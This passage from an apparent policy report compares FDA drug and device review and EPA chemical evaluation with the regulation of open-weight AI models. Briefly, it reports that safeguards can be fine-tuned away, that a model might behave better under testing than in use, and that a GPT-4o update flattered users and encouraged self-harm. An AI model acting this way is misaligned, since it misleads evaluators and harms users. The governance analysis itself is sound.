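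The last of these is difficult for a regulator, because restricting a dangerous product can lead people to use a more dangerous one. The committee suspected that efforts to reduce harm from prescription opioids, together with cheaper heroin, might have contributed to the rise in heroin use.

Congress took up the issue in the SUPPORT Act of 2018. Section 3001 required the FDA to hold a public meeting and then issue guidance on several topics, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act (P.L. 115-271)*. One topic, according to the text on govinfo, was when the agency considers "misuse and abuse of a controlled substance" in its benefit-risk assessment. Congress thus accepted that such harms could count but did not specify how much weight to give them.

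The FDA's draft guidance *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019) describes how the agency would weigh an opioid painkiller's benefits against its risks, including the risks of misuse. Reviewers first compare the drug's benefits and risks in patients who take it as labelled with those of other pain treatments. They then add the risks of misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose, both for patients and for everyone else. For example, they might ask whether a child could mistake a tablet for sweets, or how much drug remains in a used skin patch. Companies should supply evidence from emergency departments, poison control centres, police data, social media and online forums where people discuss misusing drugs.

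This goes well beyond the indicated population, but as in the ordinary assessment, the benefit is still pain relief for a defined group of patients, and the drug is still compared with other painkillers on sale, including for harms to the public. But if many dangerous opioids are already available, one more may add little risk, and a regulator using this comparison could approve a long series of them. The National Academies' committee wanted the FDA to consider the overall opioid market as well, which would make the cumulative effect harder to overlook.

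Reviewers also have to predict how people will respond to a safety feature. A tablet that is hard to crush may discourage snorting, but the 2019 draft warns that people might inject the drug instead, which is more dangerous. Something like this happened with Opana ER, a slow-release form of the opioid oxymorphone. After its maker reformulated it to resist crushing, people who misused it shifted from snorting towards injecting, and the FDA linked injecting it to an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C. In 2017 the agency asked the company to withdraw Opana ER, and it did. The medical news outlet AJMC reports that the FDA made such a request after adopting a population-level benefit-risk framework for opioids.

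The FDA can consider uses that no company would put on a drug's label, but it was slow to explain in writing how it does so. Opioid deaths had been rising for most of two decades when its draft guidance appeared, and the agency's listing for *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2026) still describes the guidance as a draft.

### Restricting who can get a drug

Warnings and guidance depend on people following them. For some drugs, the FDA goes further and makes access conditional on safety requirements through a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). The statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the agency to consider several factors for a REMS, including the seriousness of the disease, the expected benefit, the length of treatment and the number of people likely to use the drug.

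Thalidomide is the classic example. In 1998, eight years before the myeloma approval, the FDA approved it for painful skin inflammation that can occur in leprosy. Because even brief use in early pregnancy can harm a fetus, approval came with a restricted distribution programme, which later became a REMS. Its details have changed over the years, but it works roughly as follows:

1. A doctor must register with the programme before prescribing thalidomide, and must counsel each patient about the risk.
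2. The patient must register too. A woman who could become pregnant needs a negative pregnancy test before starting, regular tests during treatment, and reliable contraception. Men must use condoms, because the drug passes into semen.
3. A registered pharmacy checks that the prescription has a valid authorization before dispensing it, and supplies no more than four weeks' worth at a time.

The supply runs out after four weeks, so the patient has to pass the checks again to get more. This makes a single missed warning less likely to lead to months of exposure.

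Leprosy is rare in the United States, and after researchers reported in 1999 that thalidomide could help people with advanced myeloma, cancer patients soon accounted for most of its use, though that use was still off-label. The programme required the same pregnancy tests for women taking the drug for cancer as for women taking it for leprosy, because the danger to a fetus was the same. The controls were based on this danger rather than on the disease, so they still worked when use spread beyond the indication.

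The approach suited thalidomide unusually well because the drug had one overwhelming danger, pregnancy tests could identify most of the patients at risk, and one company controlled a small supply. Opioids have none of these advantages. Their REMS requires companies to make training available to the doctors, nurses and pharmacists who treat pain, mostly by paying for courses. The National Academies found only limited evidence that this REMS was effective. A REMS does not always give a regulator the sort of control it has over thalidomide.

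### An indication that crosses diseases

When a drug has many possible uses, the FDA can also approve a broader indication. Its September 2025 draft guidance on non-opioid painkillers, for example, discusses indications for a single chronic pain condition and for categories that cover several conditions.

A more radical case is pembrolizumab (Keytruda), an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours. In May 2017 the FDA approved it for solid tumours with a particular genetic defect, wherever in the body they began. This was the first time the agency had approved a cancer drug on the basis of a shared marker instead of an organ. Cells with the defect are bad at repairing copying errors in their DNA, so their tumours build up many mutations, some of which produce abnormal proteins that immune cells can recognize. This gave a biological reason to expect that a drug that worked in colorectal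 tumours with the defect might also work in stomach or womb tumours with it.

The evidence came from 149 patients in five trials. Ninety had colorectal cancer, and the other 59 had one of 14 other cancers. Tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in about 40% of patients, and in most of these the response lasted at least six months. Some of the 14 cancers had only one patient each, too few to judge the drug separately for those cancers, so the FDA relied on the shared marker to justify pooling the results. Because the trials had no control groups and measured tumour shrinkage, which doesn't guarantee longer life, the FDA initially granted accelerated approval. It gave full approval in 2023, after about 33% of a larger group of 504 patients responded.

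This indication is broad, but reviewers could still answer the usual questions. The patients were adults and children who had the marker and whose advanced cancer had worsened after earlier treatment. They had no satisfactory alternatives, which made it easier to judge the drug without a control group. Doctors could measure the same outcome, tumour shrinkage, in every type of cancer. The original label warned that the drug had not been shown to be safe and effective in children with brain or spinal cord cancers that had the marker.

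Regulators can evidently assess many uses together if the uses have enough in common. Pembrolizumab's uses shared a mechanism and an endpoint. It is less obvious what translation and computer programming share that would let a reviewer infer an AI model's benefit in one from its results in the other.

### What remains when use spreads

A prescription drug used outside its indication still usually reaches the patient through a doctor and a pharmacist. The doctor can consider the patient's other illnesses and stop the treatment if it fails, and the pharmacist can catch a dangerous dose or combination. But the amount of poorly supported prescribing suggests that these safeguards are far from strict. Patients may not be much of a check either. *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* observes that the public commonly assumes the FDA has approved every use of a prescription drug.

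Companies may promote a drug only for the uses on its label. This gives them a reason to run trials and apply for further indications, but a weaker one when doctors already prescribe the drug widely off-label.

Regulators also keep learning about a drug after approval. Companies must send the FDA certain reports of adverse events, and the agency can require new studies. According to its 2023 guidance, the FDA may consider how people actually use a drug when reassessing it. *Off-Label Medication* reports that the European database EudraVigilance identified 820 serious adverse events, 130 of them fatal, in connection with off-label use between 2001 and 2004. But nobody can calculate the risk from these counts without knowing how many people took drugs off-label. Quebec's records were valuable because they included that number.

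Study results can lead to changes for an entire class of drugs. In July 2025 the FDA required makers of opioid painkillers to revise their labels after two observational studies it had ordered measured addiction, misuse and overdose among long-term users. A randomized trial will compare the risks of long-term use with its benefits. This kind of correction can come very late, as the FDA's decision came decades after long-term prescribing became common.

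The FDA's strongest response is to remove a drug from sale, which it rarely does. It can withdraw approval, but it generally cannot order a recall and has to ask the company to carry one out, according to the CRS. The SUPPORT Act made an exception for controlled substances, a legal category that includes opioids. If a controlled substance will probably cause serious harm or death, the agency can order companies and pharmacies to stop distributing it immediately, and can then order a recall unless the recall itself would endanger more people.

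Even without a recall, withdrawing a drug from sale eventually stops most use, whatever patients were taking it for, because they run out of pills. But people who have downloaded an AI model's weights can keep using them without a new supply.

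## How regulators judge devices and chemicals with many uses

Most drugs reach the regulator with one indication and acquire other uses later. A surgical laser or an industrial solvent has many uses from the start, so regulators have had to decide which uses to judge together. In the United States, the FDA, which also reviews medical devices, lets companies sell some of them for a broad function such as cutting tissue. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews chemicals, and since 2017 it has changed its position more than once on whether a chemical with dozens of uses should get a single verdict or a separate one for each use.

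### Selling a device for what it does

A company with a high-risk or unfamiliar device usually needs *premarket approval*, which requires showing that the device is safe and effective. Many other devices take an easier route called 510(k), after a section of the law. For these, the company only has to show that its device is *substantially equivalent* to a *predicate*, a similar device already legally on sale. The FDA then "clears" the device rather than "approving" it.

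The easier route gets complicated when the predicate has a general use and the company wants to advertise a specific one. Suppose the FDA has cleared lasers for cutting soft tissue. The cornea is soft tissue, so a company might argue that it can sell an equivalent laser for correcting short sight without premarket approval. In 1997 a Senate committee complained that the FDA had no "consistent pattern" in such cases, and Congress told the agency to explain how it decides them.

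The FDA did so in *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998), a guidance document for device makers. Companies wanted specific uses on their labels because a rival with a specific claim could take their customers. Once doctors routinely used a device for some purpose, both they and the manufacturer also wanted that purpose on the label to protect themselves against lawsuits and to get insurers to pay.

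The guidance ranks claims from general to specific. For devices that treat or prevent disease, the ranking has five levels:

| Level | What the company claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A function | Cuts |
| 2 | A type of tissue | Cuts soft tissue |
| 3 | An organ or organ system | Cuts liver tissue |
| 4 | A disease or a group of patients | Removes cancer that has spread to the liver |
| 5 | An effect on patients' outcomes | Makes lasting remission more likely with chemotherapy |

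Claims about diagnostic devices have a similar ranking with four levels. The most general claim is that a device measures something, such as heart rate. The second is that it does so in a particular part of the body or group of patients. The third is that doctors can use the measurement to diagnose or screen for a disease. The most specific is that using the device improves outcomes, for instance that screening mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer.

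Although each step usually narrows the range of uses, the claims at levels 4 and 5 can require more evidence because they add to the claim at level 1. A laser that cuts soft tissue safely probably cuts liver tissue safely too, so that narrower claim may need little extra evidence. But a surgeon who can see that a blade has removed a tumour still needs a trial to find out whether removing it helps patients live longer.

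### When a specific claim needs new evidence

The FDA's reviewers consider seven criteria when a company wants to add a specific use to a general one:

1. **Risk.** Does the specific use bring dangers that the general use normally doesn't?
2. **Public health impact.** Does it affect many more people, or affect them much more seriously?
3. **Knowledge base.** Do the medical literature and practice guidelines already treat it as part of the general use?
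4. **Endpoints.** Can researchers judge it by the same outcomes as the general use?
5. **Tool or treatment.** Does a doctor use the device to perform a task, or is the device itself the treatment?
6. **Adjunctive therapy.** Does it require another product that the general use doesn't?
7. **Design changes.** Has the company altered the device in a way that makes it less suitable for its other uses?

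The FDA says that reviewers shouldn't add these criteria up into a score, and it declined to set a fixed rule. The fifth criterion, whether a device is a tool or a treatment, probably best explains why broad clearances are possible. The agency's example of a tool is a scalpel, and its example of a treatment is a lithotripter, a machine that breaks up kidney stones with shock waves from outside the body. A surgeon decides what to cut with a scalpel, watches the result and can stop. Reviewers can therefore leave much of the judgment about each operation to the surgeon and concentrate on whether the blade cuts properly. With a lithotripter, much more of the patient's outcome depends on the machine.

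Two rulings on ultrasound machines show how the FDA applies these criteria. The agency had cleared the machines for examining soft tissue. When a company wanted to claim that its machine could distinguish small structures such as tendons and nerves, the FDA accepted this as part of the general use, because the claim merely described the detail that a better machine could show. But the agency did not accept a claim that ultrasound could help tell benign from malignant breast lesions. It regarded this as effectively a recommendation about whether to do a biopsy, which goes far beyond producing an image of soft tissue. A doctor who relied on a false reassurance might postpone a biopsy for a woman who had cancer.

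Liposuction raised more directly the question of whether a device was a tool or a treatment. Surgeons had long used suction devices to clear away tissue and fluid during operations. Companies then asked the FDA to clear new versions for removing fat to reshape the body, which made suction the treatment itself rather than an aid to surgery. Large numbers of healthy people would undergo a procedure that nobody had tested in controlled trials. Removing so much fat raised new concerns, including changes in metabolism and permanently sagging skin. The FDA decided that liposuction was a new intended use and required premarket approval.

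The guidance describes seven other rulings on specific claims:

| Device | General use | Specific claim | Within the general use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catheter | Reaching blood vessels | Reaching blood vessels of the brain and nervous system | Yes |
| Carbon dioxide laser | Resurfacing skin | Removing wrinkles | Yes |
| Antibody test for *H. pylori* bacteria | Testing ulcer patients | Testing children with ulcers | Yes |
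| Test for the clotting protein factor VII | Assessing patients who may have a rare deficiency | Predicting strokes in adults without symptoms | No |
| Freezing device | Destroying tissue in gynaecology | Destroying the lining of the womb | No |
| Radiofrequency device | Destroying soft tissue in urology | Treating prostate cancer | No |
| Excimer laser | Cutting and sealing soft tissue | Correcting short sight | No |

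The company with the eye laser would have lost its argument, because short sight affects millions of people, the procedure could damage their vision, and nobody judges ordinary tissue cutting by how well the patient can see afterwards. The factor VII test is a purer case of a change in use, because the laboratory would measure the same protein for either purpose. Only the people tested and the decisions based on the results would change, but a worrying result could lead healthy adults to undergo invasive procedures.

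In general, a company can get a tool cleared for a broad function, but a claim about a disease or an outcome may require new evidence. The FDA says it clears the vast majority of specific claims as equivalent to the general use, sometimes after seeing clinical data, and that it included a disproportionate number of refusals among its examples to illustrate the range.

Condoms already had a general use, preventing sexually transmitted disease, when companies wanted to label them for preventing HIV, a deadly infection that was unknown when the general claim was first made. There were concerns about how much evidence of effectiveness was available, but condoms had a good safety record and would block HIV in the same way as other infections, and the potential benefit to public health was enormous. The FDA cleared the HIV claim through the easier route. A judgment about a general function can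 evidently extend to a use that nobody foresaw, provided that the product works in the same way and the risks don't change much.

Leaving aside whether a chatbot that gives medical advice is legally a device, a developer could likewise describe an AI model as a tool that produces text. The description would be accurate, but it would fail most of the FDA's criteria. Helping someone write malicious software brings risks that translating a letter does not, and the two uses share no endpoint. The model may be a tool for a programmer who checks its code but closer to a treatment for a lonely teenager who confides in it. Surgeons also have training and a professional licence, which is partly why a regulator can let them choose what to cut.

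The device rules also depend on what the company claims. The FDA refused the claim about breast lesions but left the ultrasound machine unchanged and on the market. A regulator that wants to consider how people will actually use a product needs another way to decide which uses count.

### Chemicals and their conditions of use

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress passed in 1976 and strengthened in 2016, gives the EPA a way to judge chemicals with many uses. The agency selects a chemical as a priority, then conducts a *risk evaluation*. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must write a rule to control that risk. The EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) requires the evaluation to determine whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk to health or the environment under its "conditions of use". The evaluation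 must consider especially exposed or susceptible people, such as workers or children.

A chemical's *conditions of use* are the circumstances in which companies intend to make, process, distribute, use or dispose of it, and any others that the EPA knows about or can reasonably foresee. A manufacturer therefore can't remove a use from consideration by leaving it off the label. The EPA draws up the list itself and says this requires "both fact and professional judgment", especially when deciding what is foreseeable, according to JD Supra's *EPA Amends Procedural Framework Rule*.

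A list of uses is a plausible substitute for an indication when a product has many uses, and a reviewer could draw up a similar list for an AI model without relying on the developer's description, but the work may be slow. The EPA listed 53 conditions of use for methylene chloride, a solvent in products such as paint strippers and adhesives. Hitchcock (2026), in *Court's methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*, reports that work on the chemical took 12 years, after which a court sent the agency back to start again.

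### One verdict or many

Once the EPA has listed a chemical's uses, it has to decide whether to judge each one separately. Its 2017 procedures, from the first Trump administration, called for separate verdicts, and the agency followed this approach in its June 2020 evaluation of methylene chloride. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the EPA found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses and none in the other six.

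Under the Biden administration, the EPA moved to a "whole chemical" approach, which it wrote into its procedures in May 2024. The agency would make one decision about whether each chemical presented an unreasonable risk, and then identify the uses that "significantly contribute" to that risk, according to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists. It also decided that it had no authority to exclude known uses from an evaluation, although it could examine minor ones less closely.

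In September 2025, during the second Trump administration, the EPA (2025) proposed going back to a separate verdict for each use of a chemical. It also proposed giving itself discretion over which uses and routes of exposure to evaluate.

The EPA planned to finalize the proposal in April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). A National Law Review article that describes the 2024 procedures as current also says the final version is expected in 2026. It is unclear whether the EPA has issued it.

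Supporters of a single verdict can cite the phrase "a chemical substance" in the law, while supporters of separate verdicts can cite "the conditions of use", which appears later in the same sentence. The wording doesn't obviously settle the matter, so the practical arguments deserve more attention.

The best argument for a separate verdict on each use is that the EPA regulates uses. It can ban a solvent in household paint stripper and allow it in a factory with good ventilation, so it needs to know which use causes the problem. *EPA’s Proposed Course Corrections to TSCA’s Risk Evaluation Procedures*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, adds that separate verdicts tell the public whether the agency has dealt with the risk from a particular use. Separate verdicts also let the EPA issue a final order that a use is acceptable, which it can't do if its only verdict is that the chemical as a whole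 is too risky. Companies value these orders, partly because they generally prevent states from restricting the same use.

Business groups also object that a single verdict on a whole chemical makes it look more dangerous than it is. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, filed in the methylene chloride case, argues that the whole-chemical approach "overstated risk" and excluded practices that reduce it. A company whose use is harmless may understandably dislike selling a chemical that the government has declared an unreasonable risk.

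The argument for a single verdict is that people can be exposed to a chemical through several uses, and the doses add up in the body. Suppose a solvent has three uses, and a regulator has set a safe limit for a person's total exposure. The invented figures below give each exposure as a fraction of that limit.

| Person | Paint stripper at work | Glue at home | Fumes from a nearby factory | Total |
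|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the glue only | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Uses the glue and works with the paint stripper | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Does both and lives near the factory | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A regulator who assesses each use separately finds that each accounts for 0.4 of the limit, and passes all three. Each verdict is correct for the use it covers, but the person in the last row, who is exposed to all three, is 20% over the limit and therefore not safe.

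The example depends on the same person being exposed in all three ways. If the glue users, the workers and the factory's neighbours were different people, nobody would exceed 0.4, and adding the figures would indicate a danger that no one faced. A regulator therefore needs to know how far the exposed groups overlap, which a list of uses doesn't show.

The EPA can still account for combined exposures if it judges each use separately. The Wiley analysis points out that TSCA separately allows the agency to assess them, so it could find that a use presents an unreasonable risk "in combination with other conditions of use". In the example, it could count the 0.8 that some people already receive from paint stripper and fumes when it judges the glue. A single verdict on the whole chemical doesn't guarantee that anyone has added up the exposures, since the EPA could condemn the chemical because of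 one very dangerous use.

Counting exposure from the other uses matters most, and the number of verdicts only makes this easier or harder to forget. The proposal would let the EPA leave out uses, which may be more worrying than the separate verdicts. If the EPA left the factory fumes out of its evaluation, even a careful sum would come to only 0.8 for the person in the last row.

Adding up the uses of an AI model is harder still, because its harms have no common unit like a dose.

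### Methylene chloride in court

The 2024 rule on methylene chloride banned 40 of the 53 uses, including all consumer uses, and allowed the other 13 under strict controls. Together these account for all 53, so the rule also restricted or banned the six uses that had passed in 2020. For the permitted uses, it limited workers' average exposure over eight hours to 2 parts per million, compared with the 25 parts per million allowed by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces.

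Industry challenged the rule to have it overturned, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged it to have it made stricter. On 15 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit unanimously sided with industry and struck down both the rule and the risk determination behind it. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the court held that TSCA requires the EPA to evaluate each condition of use and doesn't permit one broad conclusion about the whole chemical. The article also reports that the court stressed that the agency may regulate only to the extent necessary to eliminate the unreasonable risk.

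The EPA had already told the court in May 2025 that it was reconsidering two of its legal positions and would not argue for them at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025).

The EPA lost on the whole-chemical question, but also because it had assumed that workers would not wear protective equipment. The court found that assumption unsupported by the evidence and contrary to OSHA's standards. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, says the court was "sharply critical" of the agency's methods and held that the EPA could not dismiss information in its own records without a robust justification.

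The assumption about protective equipment may have mattered more to the outcome for methylene chloride than whether the EPA judged its uses together or separately. In 2020 the EPA judged them separately and 47 failed, so grouping could have changed the result for only six. Assuming that nobody wears a mask or gloves, however, raises the estimated exposure in every workplace. Reviewers of any widely used product must likewise decide whether to assume that people follow the safety instructions.

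Hitchcock, writing for the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, argues that the decision leaves consumers and workers exposed to a chemical that can cause cancer, damage the brain and kill. This criticism of the consequences is fair, because the rule's bans and exposure limits no longer apply. But the court did not find methylene chloride safe, and the EPA can still write a new rule. Jones notes that other courts may read the law differently.

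### Where costs and benefits come in

A drug reviewer weighs benefits and risks in one judgment, but a TSCA risk evaluation excludes costs and every other factor besides risk. The EPA cannot decide that a solvent's risk is reasonable because the solvent is cheap or manufacturers depend on it. The evaluation is therefore a precedent for how to group a product's uses, but not for how to weigh their benefits against their risks.

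The EPA considers a chemical's benefits after it has found a risk unreasonable, when it writes the rule to control that risk. For example, its evaluation of 1,3-butadiene found potential unreasonable risks to workers who breathe in the chemical in 11 industrial settings. The agency said it would consider "economic impacts, and benefits of use" as well as health effects and exposure when it wrote the rule, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene*.

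The three invented uses of the solvent show why the EPA can't avoid this later step. The person exposed to all three is at 1.2, and ending any one use would bring the total down to 0.8, so banning all three would go further than safety requires. But the EPA couldn't use the risk figures to choose between banning the glue and banning the paint stripper, because each contributes the same amount. It would have to ask what people would lose without each one and what they could use instead.

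## The drug reviewer's questions put to an open-weight model

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new general-purpose model, and a drug reviewer tries to fill in the FDA's benefit-risk table for it. The reviewer has to know what condition the model treats, which patients it is for, what the alternatives are, which endpoint to judge it by, and how its risks will be controlled.

### Filling in the table

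A drug reviewer asks what condition a drug treats, mainly to decide how much harm is tolerable. The question has no answer for a model that can translate letters and write software, because it isn't a remedy for anything in particular. The developer could offer something like "lack of expertise", but that would cover both a tourist who can't read a menu and a hospital that can't find a radiologist, and the amount of harm that is tolerable differs greatly between those cases.

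Part of the answer to the question about the population is that anyone with a suitable computer can use the model. A drug company can exclude patients the drug would leave worse off by asking for a narrower indication. A developer who publishes weights can't exclude anyone, so the population includes fraudsters, stalkers and people who write malicious software. The FDA also considers misuse when it reviews opioids, but people who misuse a painkiller endanger themselves, whereas someone who uses a model for fraud profits by harming others. The reviewer presumably shouldn't count that profit as a benefit, and can't measure the harm by averaging over users, because the victims may never have used the model.

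Users and victims can be different people even when nobody means any harm. The AI Now Institute distinguishes an AI system's users, such as the organisations that buy it, from its subjects, the people they use it on. If an employer screens job applications with a model, the employer saves time, but a good applicant whom the model wrongly rejects loses a chance at the job.

The questions about alternatives and endpoints have many answers, a different pair for each use. The examples below are invented.

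| Use | What the person would do without the model | What a reviewer might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a landlord's letter | Paste it into a free translation website | Whether the tenant understands the letter |
| Writing software for a small firm | Pay for a hosted model or hire a programmer | Cost, working features, security flaws |
| Asking about a rash | Search the web or wait three weeks for a doctor | Whether the rash gets the right treatment |
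| Summarising records that may not leave a hospital | Have staff do it by hand | Hours saved, dangerous omissions |
| Writing fraudulent emails | Write them by hand or use an older open-weight model | Money stolen |

Neither the hospital nor the fraudster can easily use a hosted model, because the hospital's records have to stay in the building and the provider may close the fraudster's account. A new open-weight model might therefore add a lot for both of them and almost nothing for the tenant, who can already use a free website.

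Developers test their models on standard sets of problems, and a reviewer could treat the scores as endpoints. At best, the scores resemble tumour shrinkage, an indirect measure that drug reviewers accept because they know what it is supposed to predict. A reviewer can learn little from a higher score on a programming test about how much better off the small firm will be, and nothing about the tenant.

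The question about risk controls again has a partial answer. Before release, a developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, remove dangerous material from the training data and attach a licence that forbids certain uses. It can also supply filters that block harmful requests, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model can switch these off. Removing dangerous training data looks more durable. Several research teams have greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology this way, although one attempt with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model didn't work. After release, the developer can't register users and ration the supply, as the thalidomide programme did.

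### What approval needs in order to work

A reviewer with better answers might still be unable to run an approval system. Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make approval workable for drugs and ask whether they hold for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. The main ones are these:

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A registered molecule | A model that other people can retrain or build into new software |
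| Known kinds of harm | Decades of data on common injuries | Possible harms with no precedent |
| Observable testing | Trials that regulators, hospitals and funders know about | Tests that developers can run in private |
| Enforceable rules | A manageable number of known firms, and insurers who pay only for listed drugs | Developers who may be small, abroad or unknown to the regulator |

Carpenter and Ezell distinguish between harms a regulator can list but can't assign probabilities to and harms missing from its list. They think AI regulators may face both kinds, and that the usual tests help less with the missing harms. In *red-teaming*, for example, experts try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, but they mostly try things somebody has already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, whose stress tests didn't include a severe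 enough fall in house prices. They add that training might teach an advanced model to behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

A drug company would find it hard to hide a clinical trial, because it needs permission to start one and relies on outside doctors and statisticians. AI developers can test a model without telling anyone, and may not document what they find. But the difference in oversight is smaller than this suggests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. They consider banking, which has more than 60,000 government examiners in the United States, a better example of close supervision.

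For new models, enforcement may be the easiest of these problems to address. Training one takes so much computing power that the owners of large data centres could notice and report it. Such reporting helps much less once a developer has published the weights, because modifying a model usually takes far less computing power than training it from scratch.

Carpenter and Ezell caution against reading their analysis as an "impossibility result", and the history of drug regulation gives some reason for patience. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the US government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies had to prove effectiveness only after 1962. In the meantime, pharmacologists and statisticians worked out how to run the trials that the law now depends on. AI researchers may also develop better tests, and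 lighter rules, such as duties to register models and report incidents, could help regulators learn what to measure.

Carpenter and Ezell also see a danger in learning this way, because the worst harms from AI might be hard to recover from. For the same reason, publishing weights is a poor way to experiment with a model whose risks are unclear.

### Changing and recalling a published model

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, which changes the model's weights. A clinic might fine-tune a model on its own letters so that it writes in the same style. Developers use similar methods to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals out. The refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a regulator can't require a safeguard that users are unable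 to remove.

People routinely fine-tune open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of such text models now exist. Modified image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can cause harmful behaviour. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the work burdensome.

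A regulator would therefore have to decide when a modified model counts as a new product. If every modification needed approval, the clinic would have to apply just to adjust the style of its letters, and thousands of other users would have to apply for their own changes. If no modification needed approval, the original model's approval would cover versions that no reviewer had examined. Modification also makes evidence harder to combine, because when two modified models cause problems, the fault may lie in the original or in the different changes made to each.

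Reviewers could deal with part of this by modifying the model themselves before judging it, a kind of testing that Casper and colleagues want researchers to improve. They would then assess what a determined person could turn the model into, much as the FDA considers whether people can crush an opioid tablet and inject it. This seems clearly better than testing only the original. But reviewers can use only the methods they know, and people will still have the weights when somebody invents a better one.

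The same permanence means that a company can't recall an open-weight model. It can take down its own download page, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI put the previous version back. It couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

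This changes how much evidence a regulator should want at the start. The FDA could approve bevacizumab for breast cancer based on one trial partly because it could revoke the approval later. A regulator of open weights would not have that option, so it would want stronger evidence before release, when nobody has yet seen what people will do with the model. Waiting may not help much either, since nobody centrally monitors how open weights are used, which Casper and colleagues say makes cost-benefit analysis harder.

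### A defined use returns with the application

The reviewer's table is much easier to fill in for a product built for one purpose. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. The company says in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) that this is the first pilot in the United States in which a state regulator has authorised AI to issue initial prescriptions. An earlier Utah pilot with Doctronic covered only routine renewals, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

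In the pilot described in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), the condition is mild to moderate acne, and the app refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. The AI may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. The patients are adults in Utah, who answer questions about their medical history and photograph their faces from five angles. The obvious alternative is to see a dermatologist, which involves a cost and a wait. The company chose acne because it considers the condition well understood and low-risk.

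Doctors' supervision loosens in stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case in which a patient has a side effect or the app refers the case onwards.

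The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Agreement with doctors is an indirect endpoint because it doesn't show whether anyone's skin improves. It is still reasonable here, since researchers have studied acne treatments for decades and the main uncertainty is whether the AI chooses among them sensibly. The safety target is weaker than it sounds, because even if none of 500 patients had a serious reaction, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 in 1,000. That is probably acceptable for creams that doctors already know well, but it would be weak evidence of safety for a riskier drug.

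The permission granted in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and covers only the services in Nolla's proposal. Nolla can't advertise the agreement as a state endorsement or disclaim liability for physical harm that the AI's outputs cause.

All this works because one company runs the app and the state knows where to find it. A teenager with severe acne could put the same questions to an open-weight model at home, and no doctor would review the answers. The model couldn't issue a valid prescription, so a pharmacy still wouldn't dispense the stronger drugs. But for many conditions, advice alone can do harm.

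Even if regulators focus on applications, the underlying model still needs some oversight. The AI Now Institute argues that developers should at least have to document their base models, including the training data, because otherwise nobody can properly evaluate the products that other companies build on them.

### Medical advice without a medical claim

Nolla told the state what its AI was for, but the makers of general chatbots usually don't present them as medical products, even though people often ask them about symptoms. In US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and regulators infer that intention largely from the maker's claims. A developer that offers a model as a general assistant can therefore probably stay outside device law, even if the model discusses symptoms fluently.

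The FDA has not settled the matter. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use *generative AI*, which produces text or images. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency had never before set out a comprehensive approach to them. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that many such devices rely on general-purpose models from other companies, and that their particular risks include uncertainty about where a device's intended use ends. The FDA's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

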